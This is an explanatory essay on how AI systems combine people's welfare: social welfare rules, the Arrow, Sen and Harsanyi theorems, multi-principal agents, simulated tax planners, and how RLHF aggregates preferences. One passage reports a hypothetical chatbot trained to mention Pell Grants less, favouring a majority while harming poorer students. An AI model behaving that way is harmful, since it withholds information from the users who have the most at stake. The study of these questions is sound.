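Governments could also demand evidence of welfare benefits from AI companies. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose this for the European Union in *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies* (2026), which *Royal Society Open Science* accepted in August. Before granting or extending a subsidy, policymakers would require an AI company to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and would then hold it to that prediction. Subsidies would include grants, tax breaks, privileged access to land, water, electricity and data, and the relaxation of rules that protect the public.

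A summary for the Oxford Internet Institute lists three conditions that psychologists widely accept as sources of happiness. Relatedness means lasting bonds with other people and with nature, competence means meeting challenges effectively, and autonomy means acting from motives one endorses. The summary argues that AI threatens all three, through chatbots that replace human company, tools that let skills decay, and flattery that keeps people online.

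The EU has not adopted the scheme, so there are no results. To apply it, officials would have to choose among the measures that economists and psychologists dispute, and a company would prefer whichever made its product look best. They would also need to know what would have happened without the product. Suppose a company predicts that its assistant will raise the life satisfaction of two million users by 0.05 points for a year. That would be 100,000 WELLBYs, worth £1.3 billion at the British Treasury's rate. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial would need about 25,000 people with the assistant and another 25,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Such a trial would be expensive, but its cost would be small compared with a benefit of £1.3 billion. Effects on people who never use the product, such as those who live beside a new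 data centre, would be harder to measure because those people would be in neither group.

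## Combining individual welfare into a social ranking

Once a designer has a number for each person's welfare under each option, she needs the rule f that turns those numbers into one score for society. Rules that treat everyone alike can still rank the same options differently. They also require different comparisons of welfare between people, so her measurements limit which rules she can use.

### Four rules

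In these formulas, the u's are again numbers for people's welfare. The utilitarian rule is the sum:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

The prioritarian rule also adds, but it first applies a concave function g, meaning one that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

With square roots, raising one person from 1 to 4 adds as much to W as raising another from 9 to 16.

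The maximin rule counts only the worst-off person:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Economists associate this rule with the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied it to goods such as income and liberties rather than to welfare.

The Nash product takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, who studied bargaining:

W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

It makes sense only if every number is positive, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

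Suppose an AI system has to choose a bus timetable for an island with three residents, and has accurate information on how well each resident would fare under timetables X, Y and Z.

| | Priya | Quentin | Rosa | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 1 | **21** | 7.32 | 1 | 100 |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 | 7.54 | **6** | 252 |
| Z | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 | **7.69** | 5 | **270** |

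The sum ranks X first. Compared with Z, X gives Rosa 4 points less, but gives Quentin 4 more and Priya 1 more. Maximin ranks Y first, and would still do so if Z gave Priya 9,000 points instead of 9. The product and the sum of square roots both rank Z first. Compared with Y, Z gives the worst-off person slightly less in return for a larger gain to Priya.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use one formula that covers all four rules, if the concave function is a power such as the square root:

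W = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + uₙ^q) / n)^(1/q)

They propose it as the reward for an AI that would set public policy, such as tax rates. Whoever sets q decides how much extra weight the worse off receive. When q is 1, the formula gives the average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum if the number of people is fixed. When q is ½, it gives the same order as the sum of square roots. As q approaches 0, the order becomes that of the product, and as q falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches maximin. On the island, X ranks first if q is above about 0.8, Z if q is between about −0.9 and about 0.8, and Y if q is lower.

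### Which comparisons each rule needs

Now suppose the designers discover that each of Rosa's points represents three times as much welfare as one of the others' points. Tripling her numbers gives X = (10, 10, 3), Y = (7, 6, 18) and Z = (9, 6, 15). Y now has the highest sum, with 31 to 30 for Z and 23 for X. So a designer who uses the sum has to know how a one-point gain for Rosa compares with a one-point gain for Priya.

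The product still ranks Z first, because tripling Rosa's numbers triples all three products and so can't change their order. The sum of square roots now narrowly ranks Y first (9.34 to 9.32). Maximin now ties Y with Z, because Quentin is the worst off in both with 6.

A different mistake would be to start Rosa's scale in the wrong place. If she is really 10 points better off than she reports under every timetable, the numbers become X = (10, 10, 11), Y = (7, 6, 16) and Z = (9, 6, 15). Every sum rises by 10, so the sum still picks X. The sum's ranking depends on how much each person gains or loses between timetables, not on whether Rosa is better or worse off than Priya. Maximin does depend on that comparison, and it switches from Y to X. The product also switches to X.

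But we can apply maximin without knowing the sizes of gains. If we replace everybody's number with its square root, the worst-off person remains the worst off, and maximin still picks Y. The option with the highest sum, however, changes from X to Z. The uneven steps that may affect satisfaction surveys therefore don't change what maximin picks, provided everyone uses the scale in the same way.

Using the product doesn't require comparing Rosa's points with Priya's, but it does require a meaningful zero for each person. In Nash's theory of bargaining, a person's zero is what she would get if the parties failed to agree. Suppose Rosa has a car and would be at 4 without any bus. Her gains are then −3 under X, 2 under Y and 1 under Z. She would refuse X, and the product of gains is higher for Y (7 × 6 × 2 = 84) than for Z (9 × 6 × 1 = 54), so having a car gets her a better timetable. We should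 expect this in a negotiation, but it is strange in a rule for promoting welfare, since it favours people who already have good alternatives.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow, who thought that comparisons of utility between people had no meaning, asked what could be done without them. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for society, and he imposed four conditions:

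1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces a complete and consistent social ranking whatever rankings people have.
2. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Society's ranking of A against B depends only on how people rank those two.
4. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else wants.

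Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people (two or more), no rule satisfies all four.

Majority voting shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose three councillors can spend a grant on a library, a pool or a park. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks them pool, park, library, and the third park, library, pool. By majority vote, the library beats the pool, the pool beats the park and the park beats the library, each by two votes to one. Majority voting satisfies the other conditions here, but it doesn't produce a consistent ranking.

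A points system always produces a social ranking. Suppose five councillors give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three rank the projects library, pool, park, and two rank them pool, park, library. The pool wins with 7 points to the library's 6. The two councillors then hear that the park would flood and move it to last place. The library now wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the library is better than the pool, so the points system violates independence. Always adopting one councillor's ranking would satisfy the first three conditions but make that councillor a dictator.

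### Sen's informational bases

Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that the theorem also rests on the often overlooked assumption that the rule uses only rankings. In the clinic with one appointment left, Dora has a migraine, Evan has a rash, and both want the appointment. If they swapped ailments, their rankings would stay the same, so a rule that uses only rankings would give the same result.

In the 1970s Amartya Sen and other economists worked out what becomes possible with more information about people's welfare. Sen and Williams describe a moral principle as a requirement to exclude certain kinds of information from moral judgements. Sen's method makes this requirement precise. We list the changes to people's welfare numbers that don't affect the information those numbers carry, then require that these changes don't affect the social ranking either. For example, if we can't compare Rosa's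 units with Priya's, tripling Rosa's numbers must not change the ranking.

The following table is based on one in Berdoz and Wattenhofer. It assumes unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and some technical conditions. It also replaces non-dictatorship with anonymity, a stronger condition that requires the ranking to stay the same if people swap places.

| What we know | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
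|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | Stretching each person's scale in any way that keeps its order | None |
| Also the relative sizes of each person's own gains | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, both different for each person | None |
| How gains compare between people | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number, and adding a different constant for each person | Sum |
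| How levels compare between people | Stretching everyone's scale in the same way | Maximin, or ranking by the best-off person |
| How both gains and levels compare | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number and adding the same constant | Sum, maximin, or ranking by the best-off person |
| Both, with a shared zero | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number | All of these, sums of powers, and the product |

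Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help if we can't compare those strengths between people. We could try to make them comparable by setting each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, but this violates independence, which is why adding the option of charging Evan £500 broke the tie between him and Dora.

If we can compare gains in welfare but not levels, the sum is the only rule left. This is an argument for utilitarianism, but it depends on our knowing very little. If we can also tell who is worse off, we can use maximin, and if we have a shared zero as well, we can use many prioritarian rules. These rules need the zero because they apply a concave function to welfare, so the value of a gain depends on where it starts. On the island, adding 100 to everyone's numbers changes the top-ranked option under the sum of square roots from Z to X. As measurement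 improves, these theorems exclude fewer rules, and designers have to rely more on moral argument.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem uses a different kind of information, people's preferences about risk. It builds on a result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. They showed that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet certain conditions, we can assign a number to each outcome so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. She must rank all lotteries consistently, and a tiny change in the probabilities must not make her ranking jump. Her preferences must also satisfy an independence condition (unrelated to Arrow's). If she prefers lottery P to lottery Q, she must also prefer a coin toss between P and a third lottery R to a coin toss between Q and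 R.

We can find Priya's numbers by setting her best outcome at 1 and her worst at 0. If she finds a third outcome exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, its number is 0.7. These numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and they represent her preferences. As with Harriet's utilities, changing the unit or the zero point doesn't change the choices they predict.

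Harsanyi's premises are as follows.

1. **Rational individuals.** Each person's preferences among lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. **A rational society.** The social ranking of lotteries meets them too.
3. **Pareto.** If everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does society. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

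It follows that society must rank lotteries by the expected value of

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where the u's are people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and the a's are positive weights. (We can also add a constant, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

The Pareto condition implies that the value of a lottery to society depends only on its expected utility for each person. Because society and the individuals all rank lotteries by expected utility, each of them values a coin toss between two lotteries exactly halfway between the values of the two. Social value therefore goes halfway whenever everyone's expected utility goes halfway, so it must be a linear function of those utilities, which is a weighted sum.

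An example with two people shows what goes wrong with a curved rule. Suppose a safe plan gives Priya and Rosa a utility of 4 each, and a risky plan tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Each expects 5 from the risky plan, so both prefer it. A planner who adds the square roots of their utilities scores the safe plan at 2 + 2 = 4 and the risky plan at about 3.16, whichever way the coin lands, so she chooses the safe plan even though both people prefer the risky one. If she instead adds the square roots of their expected utilities, the risky plan scores 2 × √5, or about 4.47, and she chooses the plan they prefer. But she then values the coin toss at 4.47 even though she would value either result at only 3.16, so her own preferences violate the independence condition.

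In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi calls these premises weak and says they should appeal to anyone who accepts this account of rationality, the Pareto condition and equal treatment. He adds a fourth axiom, that the social welfare function should treat all individuals symmetrically, and concludes that the weights are equal.

The same essay gives a second argument for utilitarianism. To make a moral judgement about two societies, a person should ask which she would choose if she had an equal chance of ending up in anybody's position. A rational person would then maximise her expected utility, which is

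(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

On the island, X offers an average of 7, Z about 6.7 and Y about 6.3.

Rawls used a very similar thought experiment and arrived at maximin. Harsanyi says that maximin is an irrational rule for decisions under uncertainty, because someone who judged every option by its worst possible result would never cross a road to collect a prize. Rawls could reply that people in his thought experiment have no probabilities to work with, whereas someone crossing a road has a good idea of the risk.

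### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem concerns von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which we infer from people's choices between lotteries, and that nothing in the theorem connects these utilities with how well anyone's life goes. Classical utilitarians want to add up welfare, so a sum of some other quantity does not vindicate their theory.

Suppose the island's residents are cautious, and each would accept a welfare level of 4 for certain in place of a coin toss between 0 and 16. Their utilities could then be the square roots of their welfare, because √4 = 2 is halfway between √0 = 0 and √16 = 4. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is then a sum of the square roots of welfare, so Z ranks highest, as it does for the prioritarian. The theorem is therefore compatible with prioritarianism about welfare.

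*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2012; first published in 1991) argues that we should attach no significance to the social welfare function being a sum. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions concern only the order in which a person ranks lotteries, and many sets of numbers fit that order. We use the ones that let us calculate expected values because they are convenient. Other sets would represent the same preferences, but the social welfare function might then no longer be a sum.

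Harsanyi replied that if Sen used people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to choose policies, it was hard to see what he gained by refusing to call them measures of welfare. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves grants that this reply misses Sen's point, but she thinks the point is weaker than Sen supposed and considers the dispute semantic. In her view, the word "well-being" did not refer to any one scale before decision theory. People could say that a life was better or worse, but their usage did not settle exactly when one improvement was twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a way to settle this and then asked whether utilitarianism, so understood, was true.

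Her defence is most convincing if we have no other way of judging the size of a gain in welfare. But hedonists would say we can compare pleasures by their intensity and duration. Survey researchers have also found that many people use satisfaction scales roughly linearly, which suggests they have some sense of equal steps. A designer who trusts either method already has a scale of welfare and can check whether people's choices about risk fit it.

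Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with an observer who already ranks risk-free outcomes by the classical sum of welfare. They assume she can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions for a rational society and the indifference part of the Pareto condition. With some technical assumptions, they prove that each person's welfare numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

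To see why, suppose that people's utilities were the square roots of their welfare. The observer prefers welfare levels of (9, 0) to (4, 4) because total welfare is 9 rather than 8. But by Harsanyi's theorem she must also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities. With equal weights, that sum is 3 for (9, 0) and 4 for (4, 4), so she would have to prefer (4, 4), which contradicts her first ranking. Unequal weights might remove the contradiction for this pair of outcomes, but other pairs would still produce one.

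This proof shows that the theorem is relevant to utilitarianism, which is all that Fleurbaey and Mongin claim for it. It doesn't favour utilitarianism over prioritarianism, because the same reasoning works for an observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the sum of the square roots of people's welfare. If she meets Harsanyi's conditions, the square root of each person's welfare must be that person's utility. How people weigh risks to their own welfare determines which observer can meet the conditions.

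The debate has not ended in agreement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepted that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse identified, but rejected the defence of Harsanyi they based on it.

### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond accepted in 1967 that individuals should meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions but doubted that society should. Suppose Priya and Rosa are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine, worth 10 to whoever gets it. A utilitarian finds giving it to Priya, giving it to Rosa and tossing a coin equally good, because each has an expected total of 10. Many people would say that the coin toss is better, because it gives both women a chance. But preferring the coin toss violates the independence condition, which implies that a coin toss between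 two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either one.

Harsanyi's general answer is that we should be at least as rational in pursuing the common interest as in pursuing our own. Diamond's supporters can reply that Priya bears the loss herself when she gambles, whereas when society gambles, the loss may fall on someone who gets nothing in return.

Another defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. If Rosa would feel slighted when the doctor simply hands the dose to Priya, her utility in that case might be −1 instead of 0, and tossing the coin would give the higher sum. This works well if the unfairness makes Rosa's life go worse. But a planner who counts unfairness that Rosa never discovers and that does her no harm has given up welfarism.

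A planner who prefers the coin toss also has to explain why she tosses the coin only once. Once it has chosen Priya, she is again about to give the dose to one person for certain, so by her own reasoning another toss might seem better. She can answer that Rosa has already had her chance. That answer is sensible, but a machine that followed her rule would have to track how each outcome came about as well as what everyone ended up with.

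Other critics reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a reason to reject it. Priya and Rosa both prefer the risky plan that gives one of them 10 and the other 0, but that plan is certain to leave them unequal. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that we should try to decide as we would with full information, and we already know that whoever will lose the toss would object if she knew the result. A defender can reply that neither woman is in that position yet, and that overruling them denies each a gamble she has good reason to want.

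### People who hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) studies an AI agent that serves several parties who disagree about these probabilities, such as a couple who share a household robot or two countries that deploy a powerful AI system together.

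In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10% sure that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse. Neither cares about the colour.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. They both prefer this policy, which works like a bet.

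A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake would never behave like this. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving everything to Alice scores 30r, halving the cake scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot gives the cake to Alice if r is above two thirds, to Bob if r is below one third, and halves it in between, whatever colour it sees. At exactly two thirds or one third, two of these options tie. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that every such policy, even one that breaks ties by colour, is worse than the bet for at least one of the two, judged by that person's beliefs before the cake is seen.

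Desai and colleagues prove that a policy which no alternative could improve for one person without making it worse for another must do two things. It must use each person's own beliefs to estimate what is good for that person. And it must adjust the weights as evidence comes in:

new weight for person j ∝ (starting weight for j) × (probability j gave to what the agent has observed)

Suppose the robot starts by giving Alice and Bob weights of 0.5 each, and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now counts nine times as much as Bob, so she gets the whole cake. If they had agreed about the colour, their weights would have stayed in the same proportion, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

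These shifts can become extreme. If Alice gives a probability of 0.6 to what the robot observes on each of ten days, and Bob gives 0.4, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.5 each day. After ten days she counts about 58 times as much as he does because her forecasts were slightly better.

Bob agreed to this at the start because he expected to win. But he and Alice agreed only because they held opposite beliefs, which can't both be right. If the true probability of red is p, the bet gives Alice an expected utility of 30p and Bob 30(1 − p). These add up to 30 whatever p is, while halving the cake gives them 40 between them. So at least one of them is making a mistake by betting, and at p = 0.5 they both are, since each has a true expected utility of only 15. Greaves reports a similar argument by the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who think we should defer to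 people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts.

Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising their own, an assumption they call critical. In practice, each might become less confident on learning that the other was equally sure of the opposite, and the bet would then lose much of its appeal.

The result is most useful for writing a contract between parties who could refuse to cooperate. Two rival governments may accept a shared system only if each expects to do well by its own estimates. A designer who aims to maximise welfare would instead use the best available probabilities and divide the cake equally.

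### Choosing the weights

A designer who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises still has to find the weights, because the theorem allows any positive ones. On the island, giving Rosa a weight of 3 has the same effect on the sum as tripling her utilities, so it changes the choice from X to Y. A weight also has no meaning until someone fixes the unit of utility, because multiplying Harriet's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten gives the same ranking.

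Harsanyi's symmetry axiom is therefore of limited help, because giving people equal weights treats them equally only if their utilities are already on a common scale. Harsanyi bases that scale on imagining ourselves in other people's positions, not on the theorem. Greaves agrees with the critics on this point. Fleurbaey and Mongin describe the possibility of unequal weights as a weakness for utilitarians, although some people defend weighted versions of utilitarianism.

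Designers may set weights without meaning to. Suppose a developer trains a separate model to predict each user's preferences and adds up the models' scores. If the scores for Harriet range from −10 to 10 and those for Ivan from −1 to 1, Harriet will usually get her way, even if the difference comes only from how the developer trained the two models. Rescaling both sets of scores to the same range is also a choice of weights.

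The rule also affects how many people a designer has to ask. Berdoz and Wattenhofer consider an AI that estimates social welfare by questioning a random sample of the population. By sampling 1,000 people out of a million, it could estimate average welfare quite accurately. But the sample would have only a 0.1% chance of including the worst-off person, so a system that followed maximin would almost certainly base its decisions on the wrong person.

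A designer can use these theorems to see what adopting a rule commits her to. If she chooses the sum, she must be able to compare gains between people and defend the weight she gives each person. If she applies a concave function to people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, she must either sometimes overrule a gamble that everyone wants or give up the independence condition for society. None of the proofs determines the weights, so she has to justify them with evidence about people's welfare and moral argument about how much each person should count.

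## What trained systems maximise in practice

Some researchers have trained AI systems on an explicit social objective, with a formula that shows how much each person counts. Chatbot developers usually train on people's choices between replies instead. This also combines many people's preferences into one score, but developers rarely choose the rule for combining them based on its effect on welfare.

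### A tax policy learned in a simulation

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set income tax in a simulated economy. Four or ten workers gather stone and wood, trade them and build houses, and some earn much more from building than others. Each worker learns to maximise a utility that rises with its money, more slowly as it gets richer, and falls with the work it does. The planner sets the rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. Every change in taxes changes how the workers should behave, so the team let them adapt to random tax rates before the planner started learning.

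In some runs the planner maximised the product of equality and productivity. In others it maximised what the team calls utilitarian welfare, an average of the workers' utilities weighted by the inverse of each worker's pre-tax income. A worker who earns 10 coins therefore counts ten times as much as one who earns 100, whereas a classical utilitarian would count them equally.

The team compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from elasticity, a measure of how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. In a simpler economy, where 100 workers each decide once how much to work, the formula is optimal in theory, and the planner arrived at very similar rates. In the building economy, the planner did better than the formula. With four workers, its utilitarian score was over 8% higher and its product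 of equality and productivity was over 12% higher. With ten workers, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a 16% improvement in the trade-off between equality and productivity.

Saez's formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on large incomes makes the best builder buy less wood and stone, which lowers the gatherers' incomes even though they earn too little to pay that rate. The comparison was fairly generous to the formula, since the team tried many elasticities and kept the one that worked best, about 3. A standard estimate from the workers' incomes would have been about 0.87. High earners also learned, without being programmed to do so, to move income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets.

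All these gains occurred among simulated workers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the tax policies depends on the chosen welfare function and on the simulation leaving out some of the ways people can respond to taxes. Real taxpayers can emigrate or hide income, for example. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as policy. They avoided the problem of measuring welfare because they wrote the workers' utility functions themselves.

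### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) worked with real people and trained their system to win votes. In each of their game's ten rounds, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule determines what each player gets back. In the most unequal version, one player receives 10 coins a round and the others receive 2.

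An equal division of the fund tempts players to contribute nothing and take a share of what others put in. A "libertarian" rule removes that temptation by returning 1.6 times whatever each player put in, but it leaves the initial inequality in place. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, so giving 2 coins out of 2 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10.

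Training a system directly on people would have taken too many games. The team therefore trained neural networks to imitate how people contributed and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won these simulated players' votes. New participants played under the learned rule and a rival, then voted on which to use in a final round for real money. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against equal division, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule. Like that rule, it paid players according to the fraction of their coins they gave, but it returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half.

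Winning votes differs from maximising welfare because a vote records which rule a player prefers but not by how much. A rule that gave three players an extra £1 and cost the fourth £10 could win by three votes to one. In this game the fourth player had some protection because she could stop contributing. When the team trained another rule on simulated players who only maximised their own winnings, that rule paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player then stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of participants preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. But people harmed by a real policy don't always have something the majority needs that they can withhold.

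### Statements that a group can accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, gave a language model a welfare function to maximise. Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits, and the model drafted 16 statements that the group might endorse. A reward model read each person's opinion and predicted how strongly that person would agree with each draft. The system combined these predictions into one score for each draft, using the family of formulas, from the average to maximin, that Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose for an AI government. It then showed the group the highest-scoring draft.

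In tests that used the average, participants preferred these statements more than 70% of the time to those of a language model that had only received instructions, and more than 65% of the time to the best opinions that people had written.

Bakker and colleagues also compared the welfare functions, and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the agreement of the least satisfied person. The drafts may have been too alike for the choice of rule to matter, since one model had written all 16 to appeal to the same few people. In the island bus example, where the rule did decide the outcome, the timetables differed sharply in who gained.

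The system also maximises only predicted agreement, and a person can agree with a statement about speed limits without being any better off. The team assumed for simplicity that agreement scores are comparable between people.

### One reward for people who disagree

Standard training on human feedback doesn't keep separate scores for different people. Developers pool everyone's choices and fit a single reward to them, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. This is the model that inferred Leon's preferences from how often he gambled, with β set at 1. It assumes that the chance of a person choosing reply A over reply B is

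σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here u represents her preferences. If she is indifferent, she picks A half the time. If she prefers A by 2 units, she picks it 88% of the time, and if she prefers it by 10 units, about 99.995% of the time.

Now suppose A wins a share p of all the comparisons that users make. The developers look for one reward, r, that makes these results as probable as possible. If d is r(A) − r(B), they choose d to maximise

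p × log σ(d) + (1 − p) × log σ(−d)

The slope of this expression is p − σ(d), so the best fit has σ(d) = p, which gives

d = log(p / (1 − p))

The fitted reward therefore depends only on how often A wins. This works well if all users have the same preferences, because d then equals their shared difference in utility.

But suppose that 70% of users prefer A by 2 units and 30% prefer B by 10. The majority choose A in 88.1% of their comparisons and the minority almost never do, so A wins about 0.7 × 88.1%, or 62%, of all comparisons. The fitted reward is therefore higher for A by log(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.475 when calculated from the unrounded shares. Yet giving everyone A instead of B changes average welfare by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6 units.

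More data would not help, because A would still win 62% of a billion comparisons. A stronger preference among the minority would not help either, because they already choose B almost every time. If they preferred B by 1,000 units, A's share of wins would fall by only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

A small difference in reward can also have a large effect on behaviour. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward based on how far the model's behaviour has moved from the original model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If A's reward is 0.475 higher than B's, the original model gives A and B equally often, and the penalty has weight λ, then the trained model gives A with probability σ(0.475/λ), where σ is the logistic function. At λ = 0.1, that is about 99%.

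The example treats the utilities as welfare, although people's approval of a reply can be a poor guide to how it affects their lives. It also assumes that a unit means the same for everybody. The Bradley-Terry model sets the size of a unit by how consistently a person chooses, so a careless user seems to have weaker preferences than a careful one even if the replies affect their welfare equally. Developers could estimate each user's utilities separately by repeating the same question many times, but measuring a strong preference this way could take tens of thousands of repetitions, because someone who prefers B by 10 units picks A only about once in 22,000 tries.

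### The Borda count

With more than two replies, the fitted reward follows a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and every pair of replies equally likely to be compared, the reward ranks replies by their average chance of being preferred to another reply.

The five councillors' points system was also a Borda count, and the fitted reward violates independence in the same way. A reply's rank can therefore depend on which other replies the developers included.

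Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking does match average utility if the differences between people act like random noise with the same pattern for every reply. It fails to match when a few people have a lot at stake. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for college. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which saves the majority a little time but may harm the others a great deal.

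They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone if it doesn't know who made them. This doesn't mean designers should always give strong preferences more influence. As they point out, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The team tested part of this on real data, in which people had judged some pairs of chatbot replies by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. They trained reward models on these judgements, then tested them on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A reward model trained only on the harm judgements scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness judgements and 25.1% for one trained on both. The team then trained a model to predict a range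 of scores for each reply instead of a single number, and judged each reply by the bottom of its range. This reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The team did not go on to train chatbots with these reward models.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average welfare a training method can lose in this way. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply, and assume that she picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a higher β means that choices follow utilities more reliably. The distortion of a method is

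(highest average utility that any permitted policy achieves) / (average utility that the method achieves)

in the worst case, with unlimited comparisons. A policy here is a set of probabilities for giving each reply. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that it can end up with half the welfare it could have achieved.

The example with the 70% majority fits this framework if β is 10. The majority then has a utility of 0.2 for reply A and 0 for reply B, and the minority has 0 for A and 1 for B. Average utility is 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B, so a method that picks A achieves less than half of the possible welfare.

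If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible replies, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

To see why, take β = 10 again. Suppose 4.8% of users value one reply at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that reply at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's faint one cancel out, so each reply wins half of its comparisons against every other. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.048, five times as high as any other reply's, but the developers cannot tell this from the comparisons.

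Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted policy, without fitting a reward. The proof that it reaches the limit is short. In it, W(N) is the average utility of the Nash policy, W(best) is the highest available, and ℓ is (σ(β) − ½)/β.

1. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, σ(β(u − v)) − ½ is at most β(u/4 − ℓv).
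2. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the best policy.
3. Averaging the first line over users and replies therefore gives 0 ≤ W(N)/4 − ℓW(best).
4. So W(best)/W(N) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the limit above.

RLHF, which picks the reply with the highest fitted reward if nothing restricts how far training can change the model, has a weaker guarantee.

| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without restrictions |
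|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion rises as people choose more reliably. Noisy choices contain some information about the strength of a preference, because people pick the option they prefer noticeably more often when the preference is stronger. If they almost always pick what they prefer, faint and intense preferences produce nearly the same results.

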